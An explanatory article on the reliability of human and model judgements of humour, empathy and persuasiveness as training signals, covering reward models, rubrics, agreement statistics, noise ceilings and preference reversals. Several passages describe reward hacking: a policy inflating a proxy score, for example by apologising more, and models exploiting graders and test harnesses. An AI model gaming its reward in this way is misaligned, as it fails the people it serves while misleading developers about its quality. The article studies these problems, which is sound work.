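# How reliable judgements of humour, empathy and persuasiveness are as training signals for AI

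## From a human judgement to a trained model

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. During post-training, developers teach it to answer people and shape how it answers. Much of post-training relies on judgements of quality. A person or a program compares the model's replies, and an algorithm makes the preferred kind more likely. A program can judge arithmetic, but judgements of humour, empathy and persuasiveness have to come from people, or from other models that stand in for people, and a weakness in those judgements can end up in the trained model.

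The best-known version of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between replies and fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies score higher with the reward model.

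### One click

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his employer laid him off this morning after eleven years and that he does not know how to tell his wife. The model drafts two replies. Reply A opens with "I'm so sorry", says that eleven years is a long time to give one place, and adds that he need not have a plan before he talks to her. Reply B calls it hard news, then suggests that he check his severance terms this afternoon so that he can give his wife some facts along with the news. A rater who has never met him must choose the more empathetic reply. She picks A, which is reasonable, though plenty of people who have lost a job would have found B kinder.

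Her click is recorded as a preference for one reply over another for this prompt, which leaves out much of what she thought. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes interfaces that ask how strongly the rater prefers a reply, some with a five-point scale that allows a tie and some with an eight-point scale that does not. Even then, developers commonly reduce the answer to a single bit before they fit the reward model. That bit shows only which reply she preferred, so both might have been cold or both excellent.

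Raters are too slow and expensive to score every reply a model writes during training, so developers train a reward model to do it. The reward model is usually a copy of the instruction-following model, changed so that it takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number. Developers fit it so that the reply raters preferred in each pair tends to get the higher number. They typically use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two replies' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. The fitted reward model can then score replies that no rater has seen, to people in situations that no rater considered.

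The language model under training goes by the name of the policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, sets out one procedure for updating it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of replies, sixteen in DeepSeek's case. Each reply *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ, and the algorithm converts the rewards into "advantages":

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

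Replies with a positive advantage become more likely and replies with a negative one less likely, while a penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from a reference copy. If four replies to the man who lost his job score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is about 1.87, and the best reply gets an advantage of about 1.6. Scores of 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.06 give exactly the same advantages, because the formula divides by the spread. A reward model that gives the replies nearly equal scores therefore pushes the policy as hard as one that separates them clearly, which matters a good deal if the small differences are mostly error.

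Together, many such updates noticeably change how a chatbot writes. The RLHF Book compares a blunt and a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation, and credits RLHF with the warm, engaging manner that users now expect.

### Replacing the rater

Few developers still rely on human judgements alone. One substitute is the model judge, a language model that developers prompt to rate or compare replies. Model judges are attractive partly because they are cheaper. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that a human preference costs one to ten dollars or more, while a model's costs less than a cent.

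DeepSeek used a language model to produce the preferences that trained its reward model for helpfulness, although *DeepSeek-R1* describes its reward models as a way to capture human preferences. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair of replies four times, with the order of the two replies shuffled at random. The researchers averaged the four verdicts and kept only the pairs with a clear enough difference, which left 66,000 pairs.

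A judge can also supply the reward directly, without stored preferences. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on another large model, a judge compares each new reply with a fixed reference reply and estimates how likely the new one is to win. That estimate, minus a penalty for excessive length, becomes the reward.

The other substitute is the rubric, a written list of criteria for a good reply. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard construction. Each criterion *j* has a weight *w*ⱼ, a model judge decides whether the reply meets it (*c*ⱼ = 1) or not (*c*ⱼ = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

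*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

In Gunjal and colleagues' work on medicine and science, a language model wrote seven to twenty criteria for each prompt. In one variant, the judge read the whole list and gave a single overall score, so nobody had to set numerical weights.

The weights in their explicit version can also be applied to the example of the man who lost his job. An invented rubric might have four criteria: the reply responds to his feelings before giving advice (essential, weight 1.0), addresses his worry about telling his wife (important, 0.7), offers a practical step (optional, 0.3) and avoids telling him how he ought to feel (pitfall, 0.9). Reply A meets everything except the practical step and scores 2.6 out of 2.9, or 0.90. Reply B clearly meets the last three criteria. If the judge decides that "hard news" counts as responding to his feelings, B scores 1.00 and wins; otherwise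 it scores 0.66 and loses.

The rubric makes the judgement easier to inspect, and people can now argue about the wording of a criterion, but it does not remove the judgement. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the method's drawback as a strong dependence on the quality of the verifier, meaning whatever decides if a reply passes.

### What a program can check

For mathematics and code, developers can often do without raters, reward models and judges. DeepSeek required the model to put its final answer to a mathematical problem in a fixed format, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as replacing the reward model with a solution verifier. In Gunjal and colleagues' formula, it is a rubric with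 a single criterion, "matches the correct answer". Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* that models learn to exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task. Still, the correct answer is set before the model responds and does not depend on who checks it.

In *Preference Data*, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. Code can check the first letter of each sentence, but it can't check whether the poem is any good, because there is nothing to compare it with. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) states that open-ended writing in general has no programmatic verifier, and that rewards learned from people's preferences are limited by the people who supplied them.

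Whether a rule can check an answer depends more on the quality being judged than on the subject. Even in mathematics, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), researchers have used rubrics to penalise spurious reasoning steps that a right-or-wrong check would miss. Large training runs therefore mix the methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* uses rule-based checkers for logic and code, a pairwise judge for tasks that nobody can verify, and a rubric for research reports.

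Humour, empathy and persuasiveness are all beyond that boundary, but for different reasons, and the differences affect what would count as a mistake.

Whether a joke is funny depends on the reader, so two people can disagree about the same pun without either having misread it. If developers average ratings from many people, the result reflects that group's taste and may change when they recruit a different group. Some disagreement comes from careless rating and some from real differences in taste, and a reward model that returns one number for each joke cannot distinguish the two.

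Empathy is directed at a particular person. The man who lost his job is the best authority on whether reply A comforted him, but nobody in the pipeline asks him. The rater instead guesses how he would feel, or reports how she would feel in his place. Counsellors and therapists could also provide an expert standard, since they are trained to respond to distress and can say what they look for. The recipient and the expert could still disagree about the same reply.

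Persuasion can be measured by its effect on readers' views. An experimenter can ask people how strongly they hold a view, have them read the text, ask again, and compare the change with that of people who read something unrelated. A rater who calls one argument more convincing is predicting that effect, or perhaps only saying that she likes the argument, and the prediction can be wrong. Experiments can come close to showing which ratings are correct, but they are expensive because they need many readers. They also measure only influence, and a false argument can change minds too.

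### Repeatable and still wrong

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, uses a thermometer to distinguish reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if it comes out the same when repeated, and valid if it tracks what it is supposed to measure. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but not valid. For a judgement comparing two replies, repetition can mean asking the same rater on another day or asking a different rater.

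The gap between a reading and the truth has two parts. The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of metrology, defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement. What remains is systematic error, which leans the same way each time. Write a reading as

reading = true value + *b* + *e*

where *b* is the systematic error and *e* the random error, which is zero on average. Averaging *n* independent readings shrinks the typical size of the random part in proportion to 1/√*n*. It leaves *b* alone. In a room at 20 degrees, a thousand readings from the faulty thermometer average 22. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a paper on model judges, accordingly link random error to reliability and systematic error to validity.

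The Stanford chapter calls reliability necessary for validity and says that a thermometer with random swings cannot be accurate in any useful sense. This is right for a single reading but a little too strong for training data. A reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons, so raters who are individually erratic can still be informative together if their errors don't lean in any particular direction.

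A more troubling case is a rater who consistently judges the wrong quality, such as one who always chooses the reply that contains an apology. She will make the same choice next month, and a colleague with the same habit will agree with her, so both will score well on any consistency check. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant something else. Her answers are stable and reflect a real preference, but about a different quality. The paper also lists emotional support among the tasks where raters may form a preference on the spot rather than report a settled one. Unlike the first problem, this one tends to become visible when raters repeat the same comparison.

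Developers can sometimes turn systematic error into random error. If a model judge favours whichever reply comes first, shuffling the order, as DeepSeek did, makes the bias favour either reply at random, so averaging reduces it. DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected replies at comparable lengths across the dataset, to limit any bias towards long answers. Both remedies require someone to know about the bias beforehand. If DeepSeek-V3 favoured replies that apologise, for example, it would have done so in all four readings, and averaging them would not have reduced the bias.

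Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates that human preferences are noisy with little bias, while model preferences are biased with little noise. This is a useful first guess, but it is not a reason to trust human preferences too much, since Lambert also warns that they can favour flattery, length and tidy formatting.

These biases matter more in training than they would in a survey, because training adjusts the model to suit them. The score that training raises is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that developers want. Here the proxy is several steps removed from the man's comfort. The rater forms an impression of that comfort and records it with a click, and the reward model learns to imitate many such clicks. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises the proxy without improving the quality behind it. If the reward model has learned to favour apologies, the policy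 can raise its score by apologising earlier, more often and at greater length, while the man who wrote in gets nothing more from it. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. In reward hacking, the policy does get better at the proxy, even on new prompts, but the proxy is a faulty measure of the quality. Because of this danger, DeepSeek kept learned reward models away from its reasoning tasks and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage.

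A program can rarely score humour, empathy or persuasiveness, so training usually relies on human judgements. The remaining questions are whether those judgements are stable enough for a model to learn from and how errors in them affect the trained model.

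## How reliability is measured and what limit it sets

The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of items on which two people, or one person judging twice, give the same answer. It depends a good deal on which answers are available. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, cites an earlier study in which people agreed on which of two replies was better roughly 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them.

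Some matches are also luck. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, recounts that the statistician Jacob Cohen worried about raters who don't know the answer and guess, since guessers will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Suppose two raters sort 100 jokes.

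| | Rater 2: funny | Rater 2: not funny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: funny | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Rater 1: not funny | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Two raters judge 100 jokes. One calls 40 of them funny, the other calls 50 funny, and they agree on 70. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "funny" for 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the jokes and "not funny" for 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.5. Kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect.

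Two other raters judge a worse batch of 100 jokes. Each finds only 20 funny, and they agree on 5 funny ones and 65 unfunny ones. Raw agreement is still 70%, but chance alone would produce 68%, so kappa drops to 0.06. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports the same effect in comparisons of language models, where kappa can be low despite high raw agreement if one model usually wins. *Understanding interobserver agreement* (2005) lists this as a limitation of kappa. The low kappa is still useful here, because someone who called every joke in the batch unfunny without reading any would agree with either rater 80% of the time, more often than the raters agree with each other.

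Researchers often describe kappa values in words. On the widely used scale of Landis and Koch (1977), a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 is "moderate". *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, a study that uses the scale, notes that Landis and Koch themselves called the cut-offs arbitrary. On McHugh's stricter scale, reproduced in *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, the same range is "weak". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a University of York text, gives the more sensible advice that what counts as good agreement depends on the use. A kappa of 0.4 would be alarming if one rater's verdict decided a patient's treatment, but it may be workable if ten thousand such verdicts train a reward model.

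Cohen's kappa needs two raters who judge the same items, and crowdsourced data rarely look like that, because hundreds of people each see a handful of items. For such data Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. With squared differences on a five-point scale, ratings of 4 and 5 have a disagreement of 1, while ratings of 1 and 5 have a disagreement of 16. Ordinary kappa treats both pairs as equal mismatches.

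For numerical ratings the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out the common version, which splits each rating into an overall mean, the item's own level, the rater's general strictness and a leftover error. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from the items:

ICC = *σ*²(items) / [*σ*²(items) + *σ*²(raters) + *σ*²(error)]

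A "consistency" version leaves out the rater term. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains the difference with raters who put faces in the same order while one of them gives higher marks throughout, so they are perfectly consistent but don't agree in absolute terms. Differences in strictness matter a lot when a developer compares one rater's 3 with another rater's 4, but not when a single rater compares two replies.

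The ICC also depends on how much the items differ in quality. If the quality of a set of replies has variance 1 and the raters' errors also have variance 1, the ICC is 0.5. If the same raters score replies that are more alike, with variance 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.2 even though their error variance hasn't changed. An ICC from a varied test set can therefore overstate how reliable raters will be when they compare two drafts from the same model.

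### The ceiling on predicting a choice

When a rater's choices are unreliable, there is a limit to how well anything can predict them. That limit depends only on the share of choices she repeats when she sees the same pairs again.

Suppose a rater picks the funnier of two jokes, and let *q* be the probability that she picks the one she usually prefers. It lies between 0.5, a coin flip, and 1, certainty. If her choices on two occasions are independent given the pair, she makes the same choice twice with probability

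*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

because she can pick her usual favourite both times or the other joke both times. The average of this over all pairs is her repeat rate, *A*. The best possible predictor knows her usual favourite in every pair and always names it. It is right with probability *q* each time, so its accuracy is the average of *q*. More data can't improve on that, since the remaining misses come from randomness in the choice itself.

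The repeat rate does not fix this accuracy exactly, but it does put bounds on it. A crude predictor could simply copy the rater's previous choice, and it would be right with probability *A*. The best predictor does at least as well, so *A* is the lower bound. The upper bound applies when every pair is equally hard. Then *q* has the same value *a* throughout, and

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = *A*, so *a* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2

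taking the larger of the two solutions. If some pairs are easier than others, accuracy has to be lower for the same repeat rate, because *q*² + (1 − *q*)² curves upwards and the easy pairs add more to the repeat rate than the hard ones take away.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices between chatbot replies with 68% consistency (*A* = 0.68), counting a tie on the second occasion as a failure to repeat. If every pair were equally hard, a rater would pick the reply she usually prefers with probability *a* = 0.8, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the best predictor would be right 80% of the time. If instead she always made the same choice on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 64%, she would still repeat 68% of her choices (36% + 32%), but the best predictor would be right only 68% of the time.

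| Repeat rate *A* | Best accuracy, lower bound | Best accuracy, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 66% |
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 68% | 68% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

With a repeat rate of 68%, an accuracy in the high sixties could be at the limit or twelve points below it. Many rounds of judging could show which is true, but two rounds can't, because they don't show how *q* varies from pair to pair.

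The same algebra applies to agreement between different people if the predictor doesn't know which person it has to predict. The 81% agreement that *MindTailor* cites would then put the ceiling between 81% and 89%. Because the ceiling can be higher than human agreement, a model judge that matches people more often than they match each other doesn't necessarily have better judgement than they do. It may just be good at predicting the most popular answer.

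All of this assumes that the two sessions are independent, an assumption that can easily fail. A rater who remembers her first answer and sticks to it will look more predictable than she is. If her taste has changed between the sessions, the repeat rate will make her answers within each session look noisier than they are.

### Noise once and noise twice

Researchers on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, studied the reliability of people's ratings long before chatbots were trained on preferences. *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) describes a service that recommended videos by email. The researchers asked 100 early users to rate the same films again after six weeks. Twenty-two did, and the researchers excluded three who had evidently copied their old answers. For the other nineteen, the correlation between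 first and second ratings was 0.83.

Noise affects the 0.83 figure twice, once through each rating. A technique that could extract a person's true opinion would be affected by noise only once, in the rating it had to predict. Hill and colleagues therefore put the limit at the square root of 0.83, which is 0.91. Their own method reached 0.62, so noisy ratings were not what limited it.

The same square-root rule sets the upper bound on pairwise accuracy, once percentages are rescaled so that 50% (chance) becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1. A repeat rate of 68% becomes 0.36, and its square root, 0.6, corresponds to a maximum accuracy of 80%.

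The general form is the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

Suppose a model judge's scores would correlate at 0.9 with people's opinions if neither contained random error, but the judge's scores have a reliability of 0.8 and a single human rater's scores have a reliability of 0.2. The observed correlation between the judge's scores and that rater's would be 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.36, and a developer who saw only that number might reject a good judge.

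Researchers can estimate what the correlation between two sets of scores would be without random measurement error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This is risky when the two sets share an error. If the judge and the raters both favour long replies, part of the correlation between their scores comes from length, and the division enlarges that part too.

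### The magic barrier

The best-known name for the noise limit, the "magic barrier", goes back to *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004). New algorithms for predicting film ratings kept reaching an average error of about 0.73 on a five-point scale, and they all performed similarly once the researchers had tuned each one properly. The paper speculated that the field might be reaching a limit set by natural variability in people's ratings.

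Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, turned the idea into a derivation. They treat each rating as the user's expected rating for that film plus a random error. An ideal recommender predicts the expected rating every time and still misses by the random error. Its root-mean-square error, a typical miss that gives large misses extra weight, is therefore

barrier = √(average variance of the random error)

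Said and Bellogín estimated the barrier from a study in which 306 users of the film site Moviepilot gave 6,299 second opinions on films they had already rated. With only two ratings per film from each user, the choice of formula matters. If the two ratings differ by *d*, the standard unbiased estimate of the error variance is *d*²/2, but Said and Bellogín's procedure gives *d*²/4. An earlier paper by Bellogín, Said and de Vries, *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, uses *d*², which puts the barrier twice as high as theirs on identical data. It is probably worth checking which formula produced a barrier before quoting it.

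Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, collected more repeat ratings from fewer people. Sixty-seven participants rated trailers five times, and only about 35% of them were consistent. Jasberg and Sizov then applied the measured spread in ratings to the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings. They estimated the barrier at about 0.669, while the winning entry had an error of 0.857, which would leave room to reduce the error by roughly 20%. This is weak support for the claim that better predictions were possible from Netflix's data, because the spread was measured on different people rating different things. If some participants remembered their earlier ratings, the true barrier is higher.

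Their simulations are more useful here than the Netflix figure. Extra ratings locate the barrier more precisely but don't lower it. As two recommenders approach the barrier, a fixed difference in quality between them becomes harder to detect, and eventually their ranking changes from one round of ratings to the next. The same probably applies to reward models, so near the ceiling, a one-point gain on a preference benchmark may be due only to chance in the labels.

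### Prolific's 66%

A recent study of chatbots appears to have reached such a limit. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, runs HUMAINE, a project in which people talk to two anonymous models about whatever they like and then compare them. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers data up to June 2026, including 50,769 votes that picked a clear winner. The researchers tried to predict those votes from the conversations, using quality scores from a language model and features such as length, structure, hedging and flattery. Their accuracy plateaued at about 66%.

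The researchers tried to improve prediction accuracy. A model judge that read both sides and picked a winner changed accuracy by only about a point, even when given the rater's own past reasoning. The researchers also had a language model explain people's choices and turn the explanations into new features. When they scored those features without showing the model which side had won, predictions got 1.4 points worse. The explanations had sounded convincing only because the model had been shown the winner.

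Prolific attributes the limit to close calls. When the winner is clear, the measured gap in quality is more than twice as large as in close calls, and prediction is easy. When the replies are close, the features barely distinguish them. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why close calls are unpredictable. The raters may be choosing roughly at random, or they may be responding to something the features don't capture. Prolific does not claim that the unexplained variation is noise, and says that only a test-retest study, which it has not yet run, could settle the question.

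Under these bounds, 66% could be the true ceiling only if such a study found that raters repeat between 55% and 66% of their choices. If they repeated 75%, the predictors would be missing at least nine percentage points of real signal. The 68% from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is just outside the range, but it comes from ten people doing a different task, so it doesn't settle whether 66% is the ceiling.

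Prolific also cites a factor analysis in which one general impression accounts for 65% of the variance in people's five ratings. This does not corroborate the 66% accuracy, although the company thinks the match is probably no coincidence. A share of variance has no equivalent to the 50% accuracy that guessing gives, and no formula equates the two measures. The 65% describes how closely a person's five ratings move together, which is compatible with almost any level of predictability from the conversation.

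Prolific, a data company, also ran this study on its own data. It has a commercial interest in finding that software can't predict people's choices, because it supplies those choices. Its *Product Updates* describes AI laboratories' demand for its experts to evaluate their models. Prolific does not release the conversations, so outsiders can't try a better predictor. The 66% may still be right, and the failed attempts support it, but for now it is the best result one team has achieved rather than a measured limit.

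### When more raters help

Developers who need a more reliable score for each reply can ask more people. If one rater's reliability is *ρ*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

*ρ*ₖ = *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

If a single rater's reliability is 0.2, real differences between replies make up 0.2 of the variance in scores and error makes up the other 0.8. Averaging sixteen raters leaves the variance from real differences unchanged and divides the error variance by sixteen, to 0.05. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8. With four raters it would be 0.5, and reaching 0.9 would require thirty-six raters.

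Some studies do report single-rater reliability this low. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* reports an ICC of 0.15 for one rater's judgement of an answer's relevance and 0.35 for the average of three raters. *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance* reports 0.17 for one rater's score of a dog's control and 0.75 for the average, which is close to the worked example. Both pairs of figures fit the formula almost exactly, but they don't test it, because the averaged ICC is calculated from the same variance estimates as the single-rater ICC. A test would need to split the raters into two panels and check whether the panels' averages agree.

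Averaging works when raters are trying to judge the same thing and their errors are independent. It helps much less when they apply different standards. In the example of the man who lost his job, suppose that 60% of raters always prefer the reply that comforts him and 40% always prefer the one with practical advice. Each rater would make the same choice every time, but two raters picked at random would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). An analyst who saw only that figure might conclude that the raters were choosing almost at random. Adding a thousand raters would make the estimate of the 60% very precise, but a reward model trained on their votes would learn to prefer comfort and would still be wrong about 40% of people. Knowing which group a rater belonged to would raise the best possible accuracy from 60% to 100%.

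A very high averaged ICC can hide low agreement between individual raters. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of about 265 people rated the accuracy of information with a single-rater ICC of 0.31, while the ICC of their average was 0.99. The higher figure means that a similar group would give nearly the same average, but it doesn't show whether the people in the group shared a standard.

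Kraus and Kroll treat disagreement between raters as error when the question has a factual answer, such as how many times a name occurs in a document, and say developers should remove it. When raters have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, some of their disagreement is information about them, though carelessness and unclear instructions still add noise.

Developers can also raise agreement by writing stricter instructions, but the ratings may then fail to measure the intended quality. Kraus and Kroll retell the case of UCLA researchers who classified television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a classification few viewers would recognise as a measure of violence.

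### Noisy items, stable averages

Averaging over items is different from averaging over raters. Suppose one model's jokes beat another's in 55% of comparisons. A single vote is barely better evidence than a coin flip. Over 1,000 independent votes, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.6 percentage points, so 55% is about three standard errors above an even split. The ranking of the two models is then fairly secure, even though nobody could say with confidence which of two particular jokes is better.

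Prolific estimates that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how individuals judge. Yet DeepSeek's models rank three to four places higher among Americans than among Britons, because even a tiny difference in individual preferences shows up over thousands of votes, especially in the middle of a leaderboard, where neighbouring models have almost the same score.

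Training needs judgements that are reliable for individual replies, because procedures like DeepSeek's compare replies to the same prompt. A preference dataset can be used to rank whole models correctly and still give very little guidance about which of those replies is the kindest or funniest.

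## Whether one person gives the same judgement twice

When a rater changes her answer on being asked again, she lowers the maximum accuracy with which anything can predict her choices, whatever her reason. The remedy depends on the reason. If she never had a preference, collecting more judgements from her won't help much. If the page layout swayed her, a better layout might help, and if she read the question differently the second time, clearer instructions might.

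### Three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026, contains a direct test of whether people repeat their judgements. Participants compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One reply in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

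| First answer | Preferred the same reply again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people failed to repeat almost a third of their choices, even though their task was unusually easy. They had asked the questions themselves, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger would want, and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially. Some of the failures were probably mild, since they included ties.

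The test is also very small. Even if the 75 judgements were independent, the margin of error on the 68% would be about eleven percentage points, and it is wider because each person supplied several judgements. With so few judgements, a gap this large between strong and slight preferences would appear by chance about one time in six, although it is plausible that people repeat strong preferences more often. The researchers relied on this gap and kept only the "much better" answers for their reward model, which left 291 pairs. The model predicted 72.8% of them, which the paper describes as approaching the repeat rate of 73.9%. But that repeat rate is compatible with a ceiling on the model's accuracy as high as 85%, so the model may still have had considerable room to improve.

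### No opinion to report

A person may answer the same question differently on two occasions because they had no opinion and gave an answer anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

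Converse found that gradual changes of opinion did not explain why people's answers varied. Gradual change should have made the second interview a better predictor of the third than the first interview was, but it was no better. Converse proposed that some people held fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random. This model fitted the answers almost perfectly on one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, but fitted the other questions less well.

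The good fit is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose people give the same answer in two interviews 65% of the time. This could be because 30% of them always give the same answer and the other 70% answer at random, or because everyone has a real leaning and follows it 77% of the time. Both accounts predict that 47.5% of people will give the same answer in all of three interviews. If opinion is evenly divided, three rounds of yes-or-no answers can't distinguish random answers from weak opinions. Over six rounds the predictions differ, with 32% under the first account and 21% under the second.

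Converse had better evidence from the open-ended parts of the interviews, where some people had brought up an issue without prompting. Their answers to the fixed question on that issue were much more stable than other people's. Both groups were asked the question in the same words, so bad wording can't fully explain why the others' answers were less stable. A developer could similarly test whether raters who follow comedy repeat their choices between jokes more often than raters who don't.

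### An opinion made for the occasion

A person can also form a real judgement on the spot, from whatever stands out. The classic evidence comes from a gambling study, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), which offered students pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose the bet they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

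Someone with a fixed value for each bet should put the higher price on the bet he chose. Among the 173 students in the first experiment, those who had chosen the safer bet priced the riskier one higher 83% of the time, while those who had chosen the riskier bet priced the safer one higher only 6% of the time.

If both methods measured a single preference with some random error, both kinds of reversal would appear. The lopsided pattern could still arise if people chose at random but always put a higher price on the bet with the big prize. Other results make that unlikely. Students reported equally strong preferences when they reversed and when they were consistent, and most of them never called a preference slight. In a third experiment, fourteen men played for real money and made each choice three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the third. Predicted reversals still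 made up 32% of their responses, compared with 5% for the opposite kind.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people attend to different things when they price a bet and when they choose between bets. People setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it down, usually not far enough. People choosing between bets have no such starting point. In their second experiment, the size of the prize affected only prices, and the size of the possible loss affected only choices.

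Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews two decades of attempts to eliminate preference reversals. They persisted in a Las Vegas casino and in experiments by economists who had set out to discredit them. They disappeared in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People who rate chatbots get plenty of repetition but usually little feedback or penalty. For example, a rater who picks the colder of two replies loses nothing and doesn't hear from the person who needed comfort.

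Slovic also describes how people tend to give the most prominent feature more weight when they choose between options than when they set values. In one problem, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the one that saved more lives. If raters behave similarly, reply A to the man who lost his job might win a side-by-side comparison because it says "I'm so sorry", while separate scores might favour reply B for its practical advice. This prediction comes from studies of other choices and would need to be tested on chatbots.

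If this is right, repeating the comparison on the same page would not expose the problem, because the same feature would stand out each time and the rater would make the same choice. Other raters would lean the same way, so the error would be systematic and collecting more judgements wouldn't remove it.

### The same word, read differently

A rater may also interpret the question differently on different occasions. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, the rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", so asking her again won't reveal how she reads the word. If she sometimes took it to mean "emotionally supportive" instead, her answers would look unstable even though each was sound for the meaning she had in mind.

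Telling these explanations apart takes more than a repeat rate.

| Explanation | Same question again | Question asked another way | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Answers vary at random | Answers still vary at random | People who care about the subject are more stable; many others take a "don't know" option |
| Opinion built on the spot | Can be stable if the same features stand out | Answers shift in a predictable direction | The shift survives incentives and careful thought |
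| Different reading | Stable if the reading is stable | Answers shift if the new wording changes the reading | Interviews reveal what raters took the word to mean |

A developer who finds that raters value different things might train a model that adapts to each user, but if the raters have only interpreted "empathetic" differently, rewriting the instructions would take less work.

### Scores of 10, 50 and 100

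Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI were. These are ratings of values and harm, so they provide little direct evidence of how people judge humour or empathy.

The researchers counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to two items with very similar prompts. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

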